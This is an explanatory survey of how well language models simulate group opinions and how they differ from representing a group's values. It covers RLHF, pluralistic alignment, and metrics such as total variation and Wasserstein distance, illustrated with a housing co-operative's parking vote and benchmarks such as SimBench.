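# Can language models simulate human preferences, and whose preferences do they represent?

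## What is the difference between simulating preferences and representing a group's values?

A language model is a computer program that computes what text is likely to follow a given passage. It learns to do this from a large body of human writing, which is full of people's opinions. Researchers therefore use language models to estimate how a population would answer a survey question, or to test a questionnaire before real respondents see it. Other users ask a model to speak for somebody, such as an absent participant in a discussion or an organisation answering an enquiry. A model without such instructions still leans to one side on many contested questions.

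*Simulation* means predicting how members of a group would answer. *Value representation* means answering or acting on behalf of a community or organisation according to its commitments and its rules for settling disagreement. *Default preferences* are those a model shows when the prompt names no person or group. A model can do well at one of these and badly at the others, and the phrase "aligned with human preferences" could describe success at any of them.

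### From base model to assistant

A base model, which has been through only the first round of training, simply continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model's output with that of a model trained further. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, replied to the same words in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his two terms.

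The further training is called post-training. In the classic method, developers first show the model well-written answers to questions so that it learns to reply. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a modified copy of the language model, which gives any answer a single score, higher for the kind of answer people marked as better. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now add other stages, including feedback from AI systems and training on problems whose answers a program can check.

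This procedure records preferences between pieces of text. Someone who dislikes a policy may still rate a clear, well-organised defence of it above a muddled attack. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Much of what the person thought is also lost before it reaches the reward model. Some early projects recorded how strongly people preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but trained only on which answer they preferred. Even if a reward model predicted all these choices perfectly, we would therefore learn rather little from it about what the same people think of taxes or parking.

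### Preferences, choices and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". The agent may be an individual or a collective, and a collective's preference need not be a simple count of its members' preferences.

A *stated* preference is what people report when asked, which can differ from what they choose when they have to live with the result. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, but they kept the distinction between stated preferences and "revealed" ones, which an observer infers from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual explanation for the gap, which is that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and what is respectable to say,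 whereas choices involve trade-offs. For example, a resident may tell a pollster that visitors should pay for parking, but send her own visitors to the next street to avoid the charge.

Language models also show a gap between the values they state and the values they act on. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked the values of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, first from each model's choices between pairs of named values and then from the actions it picked in a set of dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, the two rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rankings based on actions were also more consistent. The study covers only two models, both now old, but its result is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its own values as a measurement of its default preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences*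 (2026) avoids this problem by requiring twenty models from ten providers to perform the tasks they chose.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that participants conveyed their preferences to an AI agent more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions, apparently because they had trouble putting what they wanted into words. Many did not recognise which method worked better for them and delegated to the less accurate agent.

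A *considered value* is what a person endorses on reflection, together with the reasons for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values. Suppose two residents both rank paid guest parking above free guest parking. One thinks that people without cars should not subsidise people with them, while the other wants to close a budget gap. If a grant closes the gap, only the second has a reason to change her mind, but we couldn't learn that from their rankings. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that developers using RLHF have substituted preferences for values, relying on an economic theory whose assumptions may not hold. Values also change over time, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model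 them as changing with experience, social contact and the use of AI assistants.

The defence of preferences is that one can count them. A forecast of how people will vote meets the actual vote, and the forecaster is right or wrong by so many points; nobody has a comparable instrument for considered values. This defence seems sound for simulation, where the answers people give are the very thing to predict. It is much weaker for value representation, where a group may have commitments that no tally of current answers contains. (The word "value" causes trouble of its own here. In reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward, and, as Lambert notes, papers on RLHF do not always separate this from the moral sense.)

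### A vote on guest parking

Consider a housing co-operative with 200 members. Of these, 110 favour paid guest parking and 90 oppose it. Charging guests would be a change to the co-operative's rules, and its bylaws require two thirds for a change. Two thirds of 200 is 133⅓, so the proposal needs 134 votes and is 24 short. Assume that every member votes, and votes as he or she has said. Someone now gives these facts to a language model and makes four separate requests:

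1. Predict how the members will vote.
2. Answer as one member drawn at random.
3. Give your own view of paid guest parking.
4. Reply, on the co-operative's behalf, to a visitor who asks whether it has decided to charge for guest parking.

The prediction should be 55% for paid parking and 45% against. This split is the *preference distribution*, the share of a stated population that chooses each answer. The 200 members are the *target population*, the people whose answers the prediction is judged against. *Simulation fidelity* is how closely a model's answers match theirs. "The members favour paid parking" is true of the majority but useless as a forecast, because it would be true whether 51% or 99% were in favour.

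When the model has to answer as a random member, no single reply can be a mistake, since there are members on both sides. It has to be judged over many replies, of which about 55% should be "for", so a model that always replies "for" fails. But that model does better if the task is to guess each member's vote with no information to tell the members apart. Saying "for" every time is right for 110 of the 200 members, or 55%, while answering at random in the correct proportions is right only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). A model can therefore be better at predicting individual members but worse at matching the spread of views in the group, and a study that reports only one of these measures doesn't show how the model does on the other.

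The co-operative's ballot is no reason for the model to give a particular answer when someone asks for its own view. The model may favour the charge, oppose it or decline to take sides, and its developer may have good reasons to want one of these answers. If the model's answer happens to match that of the 110 members, that is a coincidence and not evidence of skill at simulation. A researcher can record the model's default preference, test how stable it is, and compare it with the answers of various populations.

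A model answering on the co-operative's behalf should say that the co-operative has adopted no change. "We have decided to charge" would be false, though most members would like it to be true. "The co-operative is against charging" would also be wrong, because a proposal that falls short of two thirds leaves the old rule in force and commits nobody to a view of its merits. Nor should the model's replies mirror the distribution of opinion. A spokesman who announced the new charge to 55 of every 100 callers would reflect the membership in a sense, but he would be telling those 55 something false. The model needs to know the two-thirds rule. It could then answer correctly with quite poor information about opinion, as long as it knew that fewer than 134 members supported the charge.

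Political theorists drew much the same distinction long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the views of representation that Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967. *Descriptive* representation is judged by how accurately the representative resembles the represented, and *substantive* representation by what the representative does for them. Pitkin also asked how a representative gets the position and how constituents can punish one who ignores their wishes, questions that are hard to apply to software. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* observes that German has separate verbs for the two ideas: *darstellen*, to portray, and *vertreten*, to act for. Simulating a group's preferences corresponds to the first, and representing its values to the second.

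Simulating preferences and representing a group's values are related. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) ask when a language model is good enough to stand in for an absent person in a group decision. They set up the problem with a *social choice function*, which maps all participants' preferences to an outcome, and a *decision mechanism*, the procedure that turns what participants say or do into that outcome. They argue that requiring an exact copy of a person's behaviour is too strict, because much of what a person says doesn't affect the result, and that judging each reply separately is too lax, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion. They instead treat proxies as equivalent to the people they replace if the mechanism produces the same expected payoffs for the participants.

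If 200 simulated voters replaced the members in the parking vote and 125 voted for the charge, the forecast would be 15 votes too high. The simulated voters would still be faultless proxies under the two-thirds rule, because the result would still be no change. They would fail as proxies if 140 voted in favour, because the proposal would then pass. If the bylaws required only a simple majority, 125 votes would again do no harm, but an error of the same size in the other direction, down to 95, would reverse the result. How much error a group can tolerate thus depends on how it decides. Jarrett and colleagues judge proxies by the worst case over a class of decision mechanisms, so the standard gets stricter as that class widens. Even perfect proxies would only cast the members' votes, and somebody would still have to apply the bylaws and speak for the co-operative.

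### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the technical work on these questions is called *pluralistic alignment*. It starts from the premise that people disagree, and that a model fitted to the "average" human preference treats their disagreement as noise. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model might do better.

*Overton pluralism* means covering the range of reasonable views. It is named after the "Overton window", a political scientist's term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every answer in W(x), so if asked about guest parking, it would give the arguments for and against charging.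 It is difficult to decide which views belong in the window. A view held by 90 members clearly does, but it is less clear whether a view held by three does, and a careless choice produces false balance.

*Steerable pluralism* means answering from a stated perspective. The model is given a question and an attribute, which may be a group, a school of thought or a particular value, and its answer faithfully reflects that attribute. Making a model answer as a named group or person would is called *steering*. The simplest way to do this is with a *persona prompt*, which describes the person and asks the model to answer as them, such as "Answer as a member who does not own a car." Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can lead to stereotyped answers.

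*Distributional pluralism* is matching a population's shares. A model M has this property with respect to a population G if, for a given prompt x, it is as likely to give any response y as G is. In symbols:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every answer y.

For the co-operative, this means P_M(for) = 0.55 and P_M(against) = 0.45. To apply the definition, one must first specify a population, and Sorensen and colleagues do not claim to know what that population is for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The definition is also strictly proportional, so a model that satisfies it will express a harmful opinion as often as people in the population hold it.

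These goals are different, and one model may be unable to meet them all at once. A single reply that lays out both sides of the parking dispute is good Overton pluralism, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants a simulated member to pick a side. Answering as a random member is the pure case of distributional pluralism. Predicting the vote uses the same shares but states them in one sentence, and a model may be able to write "55 to 45" without being able to produce answers in that ratio.

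The reply on the co-operative's behalf is the hardest to classify. Steerable pluralism is the closest match, but a model steered to "the members of the co-operative" could reasonably answer "for", since most members are in favour. It gives the correct reply only if it is given the bylaws and asked to speak for the organisation they govern.

### Whose judgments define success

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, add a second question to the first. One layer of their scheme states what the model should do with disagreement, and here they keep the three kinds of pluralism. The other layer states whose judgments define success: a population taken as a whole, a country or region, or a subgroup marked out by attributes such as age or religion. (Predicting what one particular user will like is personalisation, which they treat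 as a neighbouring field.) They write the distributional goal as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where H stands for the human answers and g for the group in question. The sign is "approximately equal" partly because researchers estimate the human shares from samples and seldom know them exactly.

The choice of group g matters because a forecast can be right for a whole group and wrong for its subgroups. Suppose that 100 members of the co-operative own cars and 100 do not, and that 25 of the owners and 85 of the others favour paid guest parking, for a total of 110. A model that predicts 85 owners and 25 others in favour gets the same total, so its forecast is perfect for the whole membership but wrong by 60 percentage points for each half. Wu and Bodhwani prove that this can happen by constructing a case of the same form, but the case does not show how often real models make this error. Tests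 on the total cannot detect it, so a forecast for car owners has to be tested on car owners.

They also sorted the literature by their two layers. Of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics, 29 stated both an eligible goal and a human reference grounded in data. Some of these works appear under more than one heading, so there are 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All four Overton entries were measured against an undivided population. Many of the other 41 works had different aims, so the omission was not necessarily careless. Still, readers cannot assume that a paper in this field names both its goal and the people it uses as a reference.

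Both layers concern individuals' judgments, and a bylaw is not an individual's judgment. Wu and Bodhwani recognize this limit and ask researchers to "separate descriptive fidelity from normative choice", because learning what people believe is a different task from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Representing a group's values therefore also requires stating the rule by which the group turns its members' judgments into a position, because the distribution of judgments alone does not determine that position.

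Suppose a model endorses paid guest parking every time anyone raises the subject. It agrees with most members of the co-operative but disagrees with three quarters of the car owners. It gets the distribution of members' views badly wrong, at 100 to 0 instead of 55 to 45, and it misinforms a visitor who wants to know what the co-operative has decided. The people who compared answers during its post-training may have liked its replies for their clarity. Each of these is a finding about human preferences, and someone who reports that the model "matches human preferences" could mean any of them. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state the goal, the reference population and how they sampled it, how they collected people's judgments and the model's answers, and which metric tests the claim. A claim about the co-operative that meets this standard might read, "Asked 1,000 times to answer as a random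 member, the model chose 'for' 560 times, compared with 110 of 200 members in a poll of the whole membership." A reader can check this claim and see that it doesn't cover the car owners, the model's default view or the bylaws.

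## How is the match between a model's answers and people's answers measured?

When a question has only two possible answers, as in the vote on guest parking, we can measure the match by taking the difference between the model's percentage and people's percentage for one answer. Most survey questions offer more than two answers, and we can add up the errors in several reasonable ways. The choice of method can change which of two models scores better, and even whether a model beats a blind guess.

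Suppose a town asks its residents about traffic noise. Half call it no problem, 30% a minor problem and 20% a serious problem. When a language model answers many times as a resident, it picks "no problem" 80% of the time, "minor problem" 15% and "serious problem" 5%.

### Distances and scores

The simplest measure is *total variation distance*, or TV. If P(y) is the share of people who choose answer y and Q(y) is the model's share, then

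TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over all the answers. For the town this is ½ (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30. The half is there because an excess on one answer is always a shortfall on another, and without it we would count every error twice. A TV of 0.30 means that 30 of every 100 model answers would have to change for the shares to match.

TV does not depend on the order of the answers. One model might give 30/50/20, which moves 20 points from "no problem" to "minor problem". Another might give 30/30/40, which moves the same 20 points to "serious problem". Both have a TV of 0.20, although the second gives a more distorted picture of how much the noise bothers people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced OpinionQA, a widely used set of American poll questions, therefore uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the answers have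 to move as well as how many. It numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplies each share of answers moved by the number of options it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other.

In practice, one calculates the Wasserstein distance by adding the gaps between the people's running totals and the model's. After the first and second options, the people's totals are 0.50 and 0.80, and the model's are 0.80 and 0.95. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.45. The distances for the two models that moved 20 points are 0.20 and 0.40.

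The numbering makes the step from "no problem" to "minor" as large as the step from "minor" to "serious", but nobody has asked the residents whether they see the steps as equal. Some answers don't fit on a scale. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* left refusals out of the distance calculation and compared them separately, and it placed a final hedging option such as "Neither" at the mean of the other options.

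The largest possible Wasserstein distance with k options is k − 1. Dividing by it and subtracting from 1 gives the *alignment score*,

A = 1 − W(P, Q) / (k − 1),

which is 1 for a perfect match. The model of the town scores 1 − 0.45/2 = 0.775. This sounds respectable until one works out the score of a uniform guess, which gives each answer a third. That guess gets 0.85. Somebody who knew nothing about the town, and said so, would beat the model. High alignment scores are also easier to get than they look: on this question even the worst possible model, which calls the noise a serious problem every time, scores 0.35.

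Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, build the uniform guess U into the score itself:

S = 100 (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A perfect model scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything worse than a uniform guess scores below 0. In the town, TV(P, U) is 0.167, so the model scores 100 (1 − 0.30/0.167) = −80. It does worse than the uniform guess because it exaggerates the majority. Its top answer is still right, whereas the uniform guess has no top answer, so the model would have been useful to a newspaper that only wanted to know the most common view.

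| Answers (no / minor / serious problem) | TV | Wasserstein | Alignment score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/15/5 (the model) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.775 | −80 |
| 20/30/50 (people's shares reversed) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −80 |
| 33/33/33 (uniform guess) | 0.167 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 45/30/25 (a good model) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 70 |

The reversed answers in the second row describe a town where half the residents have a serious noise problem. They get the same TV and relative score as the model's answers, and only their Wasserstein distance and alignment score differ.

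The relative score is also misleading when people are almost evenly divided. If the residents split 34/33/33 and a model predicts 40/30/30, most readers would call that a good forecast, but it scores −800 because the uniform guess is almost perfect. If the residents split exactly evenly, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between people's answers and the uniform guess across the whole dataset. If that average were 0.40, the model of the town would score +25 instead of −80 for the same answers. Their scores are useful for ranking models on one benchmark (the best of the 45 they tested reached 40.80), but a score on a single question means little by itself.

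For answers that have no natural order, many researchers use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q), and averaging the results, ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M). Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state the base of the logarithm and whether they report the divergence or its square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. These choices change the reported number. For the town, the divergence is 0.078 in base 2 and 0.054 with natural logarithms, and the corresponding distances are 0.280 and 0.233. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Wasserstein distance, a Jensen–Shannon distance and the average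 of the two, and counts refusals as an answer in the Jensen–Shannon part.

None of these numbers shows which opinions a model leaves out. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model leaves out a view that one person in ten holds. A researcher who cares about small minorities has to check separately whether their views are missing.

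### Choosing something to beat

A uniform guess is easy to beat, so *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger baseline. Its data come from an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Respondents said whether they would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions, which of three brands they would choose, and how many packets they would take. The researchers asked ten models the same questions and compared each model with a baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the human answers pooled over all 12.

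For the number of packets, the pooled baseline had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.641 from the human answers, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 1.467. Some models came fairly close to the mean number of packets but still did worse than the baseline because they got the spread wrong. For the choice of brand, the best model did much better than the baseline, with an average Jensen–Shannon figure of 0.014 compared with 0.074. Moon and colleagues also calculated the figure for correctly predicting the favourite brand under every promotion but assigning it 100% of the choices. This gave 0.216, far worse than the pooled shares.

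A small average error can be misleading. When the choice was whether to buy noodles at all, four models chose to buy every time. They were off by only 4.8 percentage points on average, because about 95% of the human respondents also bought, but the promotions being tested had no effect on the models' answers.

A model that loses to the pooled baseline may still be useful, because the baseline consists of answers from the people the model is supposed to predict. Anyone who had those answers wouldn't need a simulation. But the comparison does show whether a model has picked up the effect of the promotions or only the general habits of noodle buyers.

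### Subgroups and small samples

The overall scores can also hide errors that cancel out between groups, as with the car owners in the co-operative. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the first group 80% say yes and in the second 20% do, but the model predicts the reverse. The overall split is 50/50 for both the people and the model, so the TV is 0 and the alignment score is 1. Within each group, the TV is 0.60, the alignment score is 0.40 and the relative score is −100. The whole population has no relative score because the people's overall answers are exactly uniform. A model that predicted 50/50 for both groups would have the same perfect overall alignment score, with half the TV in each group.

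The best way to combine results from different groups depends on the claim they are meant to support. Averaging over respondents lets large groups dominate, while averaging over groups gives a small sect the same weight as a large church. Reporting the result for the worst-matched group shows a failure that either average can hide. Wu and Bodhwani don't consider any of these methods correct in general.

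Testing many subgroups leaves few respondents in each, and small samples make even a perfect model look wrong. Suppose the true shares in the town are 50/30/20 and a model predicts them exactly. A random sample of 100 residents will seldom match those shares exactly. The usual formula for sampling error implies that the average TV between the true shares and a sample of n people is about 0.54/√n here, which is 0.11 for 25 people, 0.05 for 100 and 0.02 for 1,000. If we keep the uniform guess's distance at 0.167, the perfect model's relative score averages about 35 with 25 respondents, 67 with 100 and 90 with 1,000.

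These figures are a ceiling on a model's score. A score of 60 may be close to the ceiling for a sample of 100 people but is clearly below it for a sample of 1,000. A researcher with the individual answers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the respondents randomly into two halves and measuring the distance between the halves' answers. This distance is about twice the sampling error of the full sample, because each half has fewer people and both have sampling error.

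For this reason, Hu and colleagues tested subgroups only in their five largest surveys, and only by one attribute at a time, such as sex or age, so they could not test women aged 30 to 49. A larger sample would not solve every problem because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, human percentages also depend on the question's wording, the order of the answers, the weights applied to respondents and the survey date. They add that a difference between two countries may come from the translation.

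### Three ways to get a distribution out of a model

Researchers count people to find the share who gave each answer. A model has no population to count, so researchers have to get its shares another way.

The first way is to read the *token-probability distribution*. The researcher writes out the question with lettered answers, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and "C" as the next piece of text. These probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the model could also continue with something else. If they are 0.56, 0.105 and 0.035, dividing each by their total of 0.70 gives the town's 80/15/5 split. This ignores the other 30% of the probability, some of which may be on words that begin a refusal. The method needs only one query, but not every provider discloses the probabilities.

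The second way is repeated sampling, which means asking the question many times and counting the replies. Moon and colleagues did this with a range of demographic profiles that matched their respondents. If the reply is a single letter and the software draws it in proportion to the model's probabilities, the counts will approach the token-probability distribution. They may not if the model writes out its reasoning first. If the software always picks the most probable letter, repeating the same query gives the same answer every time. Sampling also adds noise to the model's side of the comparison.

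The third way is to ask the model for the percentages outright. It writes something like "A: 50%, B: 30%, C: 20%", which researchers call the *verbalised distribution*. The model is describing a group from outside rather than answering as a member of it. Its percentages may not match the answers it would give if asked the question directly.

### The pull of the letter A

Early studies mostly read token probabilities, which depend heavily on how the question is laid out. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) measured how far changes to a survey question moved the answers of Meta's Llama 2 models. Changing the order of the options shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 45.8, compared with about 12 for typing errors in the question.

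In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether 43 models favor certain answer letters, using 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They asked each question with the answers in many different orders but kept the letters in alphabetical order. A model that attends only to the content of the answers should then choose each letter equally often. All the models departed substantially from this, and small ones often chose "A" almost regardless of what it stood for. When "male" and "female" were swapped in the question about sex, GPT-2 went from overrepresenting one sex to overrepresenting the other.

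The standard correction is to average each answer's probability over all orders of the answer options. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.8 whatever the yes-or-no question, "yes" gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, which averages to an even split of 0.5. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after this correction, base models gave nearly uniform answers to every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. The answers of models with post-training varied more from question to question but were still closer to uniform than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came nearest to the human data, was closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions.

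This changes how we should read earlier comparisons between models and social groups. If a model's answers are close to uniform, it will align best with whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and on surveys from about 60 countries, and found the same relation. The groups that OpinionQA's base models had seemed to represent best, such as people on lower incomes and political moderates, had the answers closest to uniform in their categories, and the answers of the poorly represented over-65s were furthest from uniform. The earlier result may therefore mostly reflect how evenly each group's answers were spread. Before the correction, however, three large models with post-training did not follow the pattern. The newest models in the study were GPT-4 and Llama 3, and all the results rest on token probabilities,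 which later work gave further reasons to distrust.

### Knowing a distribution and producing it

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first told a model the probability that a coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from the stated probabilities, but it came much closer when it wrote out the percentages or a string of 30 flips.

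They then repeated the comparison on real opinions. Five models had to reproduce the answers of American demographic groups and national populations, as well as Democrats', Republicans', men's and women's ratings of how likely they were to read each of a set of books. The figures are average total variation (TV) distances, so lower is better, and a uniform guess scored 0.363.

| Model | Verbalised percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
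|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

So GPT-4 did much better or much worse than a uniform guess, depending only on how the researchers extracted its answers. Token probabilities did badly because they were concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them improved GPT-4's result considerably, to 0.273, but barely improved Llama 3's.

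Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a *knowledge-to-simulation gap*: the models could describe a distribution better than they could draw from it. The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Some of it probably comes from the method, since 30 letters can only approximate a distribution. They calculated that 30 faithful draws from the true human shares would on average still be 0.115 away from them. (The string is also not the same thing as repeated sampling, because the model writes all 30 letters in one reply and can see the earlier ones.)

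Crowd workers given the same task for the American questions and the books averaged 0.250, and GPT-4's percentages averaged 0.204. The researchers were not very impressed by this result, because people are known to be bad at guessing their political opponents' views, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) show a problem with relying only on verbalised percentages, which had looked like the best method after the previous result. They gave three open models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and told them which country to answer for. The percentages again came closer to the human distributions, with average alignment scores of 0.843 to 0.875, compared with 0.765 to 0.804 for token probabilities. But on 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest percentage was not the one with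 the highest token probability. A model might write that most people in a country consider religion very important and then, asked to reply as one of them, choose "rather important" every time.

The verbalised percentages were also not clearly better than token probabilities at identifying the most common human answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, they were slightly ahead for two of the models and slightly behind for the third. They were better at matching the spread of people's answers, which Liu and colleagues measured with normalised entropy. This is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they are evenly divided among the options. With no country named, the average was 0.77 for people. It was 0.83 to 0.87 for verbalised percentages, which were spread a little too evenly, and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities, which were much too concentrated.

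The problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found returns when a model spreads its percentages almost evenly across the options. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model trained mostly on English, for percentages without naming a country. Of the 66 countries they compared with its answers, Mongolia matched second best, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia ranked high because Mongolians' answers to these questions are close to uniform. A uniform guess would have scored 0.863, and the model scored 0.888. For the United States the model scored 0.892, but a uniform guess would have scored only 0.800. If we rescale the scores so that the uniform guess is 0 and a perfect match is 100, the model gets 18 for Mongolia and 46 for the United States. For the other five models that Liu and colleagues tested this way, Mongolia ranked between 8th and 26th.

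Their remedy is to mix the two distributions, with weights that keep the top answer from the token probabilities and as much as possible of the shape of the percentages. Over six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the average TV from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell from second to tenth for OLMo. The procedure optimises for agreement, so the gain is not independent evidence that the mixture is better. The higher TV makes the mixture worse for forecasting a survey, but it is more useful for finding out what a deployed model would reply.

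To simulate respondents, Meister and colleagues suggest using a random-number generator to draw answers according to the model's percentages. If the percentages are right, this gives the right spread of answers on each question. But drawing the answers to each question separately loses the connection between a respondent's answers, so a simulated resident who calls traffic noise a serious problem is no more likely than her neighbours to want a lower speed limit.

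## How closely do models reproduce the answers of groups and of individuals?

Researchers often call a set of simulated survey respondents a *silicon sample*, a term that Argyle and co-authors introduced in 2023. They took the demographic details of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, and turned each person's details into a short first-person backstory. OpenAI's GPT-3 then answered as that person, so that each human respondent had one simulated counterpart. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the method estimates the population's votes as

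P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B),

where the sum runs over all the backstories. The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people in the population, which corrects for the fact that some kinds of people write far more of the internet than others. The model supplies P(V | B), the way such people vote. *Algorithmic fidelity* was the name for how well a model captures patterns of this kind, for attitudes and behaviour as well as votes.

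In one test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Republicans and Democrats, and 2,873 hired judges assessed 7,675 of the lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. Two further tests found that people's backgrounds, attitudes and reported behaviour were related in similar ways in the human and GPT-3 answers. The conclusion was that researchers in American politics could confidently explore hypotheses on simulated respondents before paying for human subjects, though not that GPT-3 could simulate a particular individual. The word lists are weak evidence for this conclusion, because a model could write convincing lists and still produce different kinds of list in the wrong proportions.

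In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) tested how well ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo could reproduce the answers of 7,530 ANES respondents. They gave the model each person's age, sex, race, income, education, party and political interest, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how warmly that person felt towards various social and political groups. They repeated this 30 times for each respondent. The model's average scores were close to the human averages, but its individual scores varied less than the human ones.

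The simulated data matched the relations between variables less closely. Survey researchers use regression to estimate, for example, how much warmer older people feel towards a party than younger people with the same income and education. Bisbee and colleagues found that 48% of such estimates differed significantly between the simulated and the human data, and that 32% of those pointed in the opposite direction. About 15% of all the estimates would therefore have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion. The same prompt also gave significantly different results in April and July 2023, because OpenAI had changed the model. By the autumn nobody could repeat the April run, since the old version was no longer available.

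### Twenty datasets and 45 models

Both of these studies concerned American politics, and each relied mainly on one model. Hu and colleagues built SimBench to test how far such results hold for other questions and populations. They converted 20 datasets to a single multiple-choice format. Depending on the dataset, people say what they would do in a situation, describe themselves, or judge something, such as a joke. A few datasets contain factual questions, where the model has to predict people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. The participants come from more than 130 countries, and 8 of the datasets use representative samples.

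In the main part of the benchmark, which has 7,167 test cases, models predict the answers of everyone in a dataset. In another 6,343 cases, they predict the answers of a group with one stated attribute, such as people aged 30 to 49. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 45 models, with a relative score of 40.80, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is a uniform guess. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten did worse than a uniform guess.

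An average of 40 hides large differences between datasets. The table gives the range of scores for the five best models.

| Dataset | What people were asked for | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Opinions, United States | 59 to 67 |
| Afrobarometer | Opinions, African countries | 44 to 49 |
| Latinobarómetro | Opinions, Latin America | 2 to 20 |
| Choices13k | Choices between gambles | −18 to 16 |
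| Jester | Ratings of jokes | −25 to −8 |
| OSPsychMACH | Machiavellian attitudes | −33 to −9 |
| MoralMachine | Choices in moral dilemmas | −57 to −11 |

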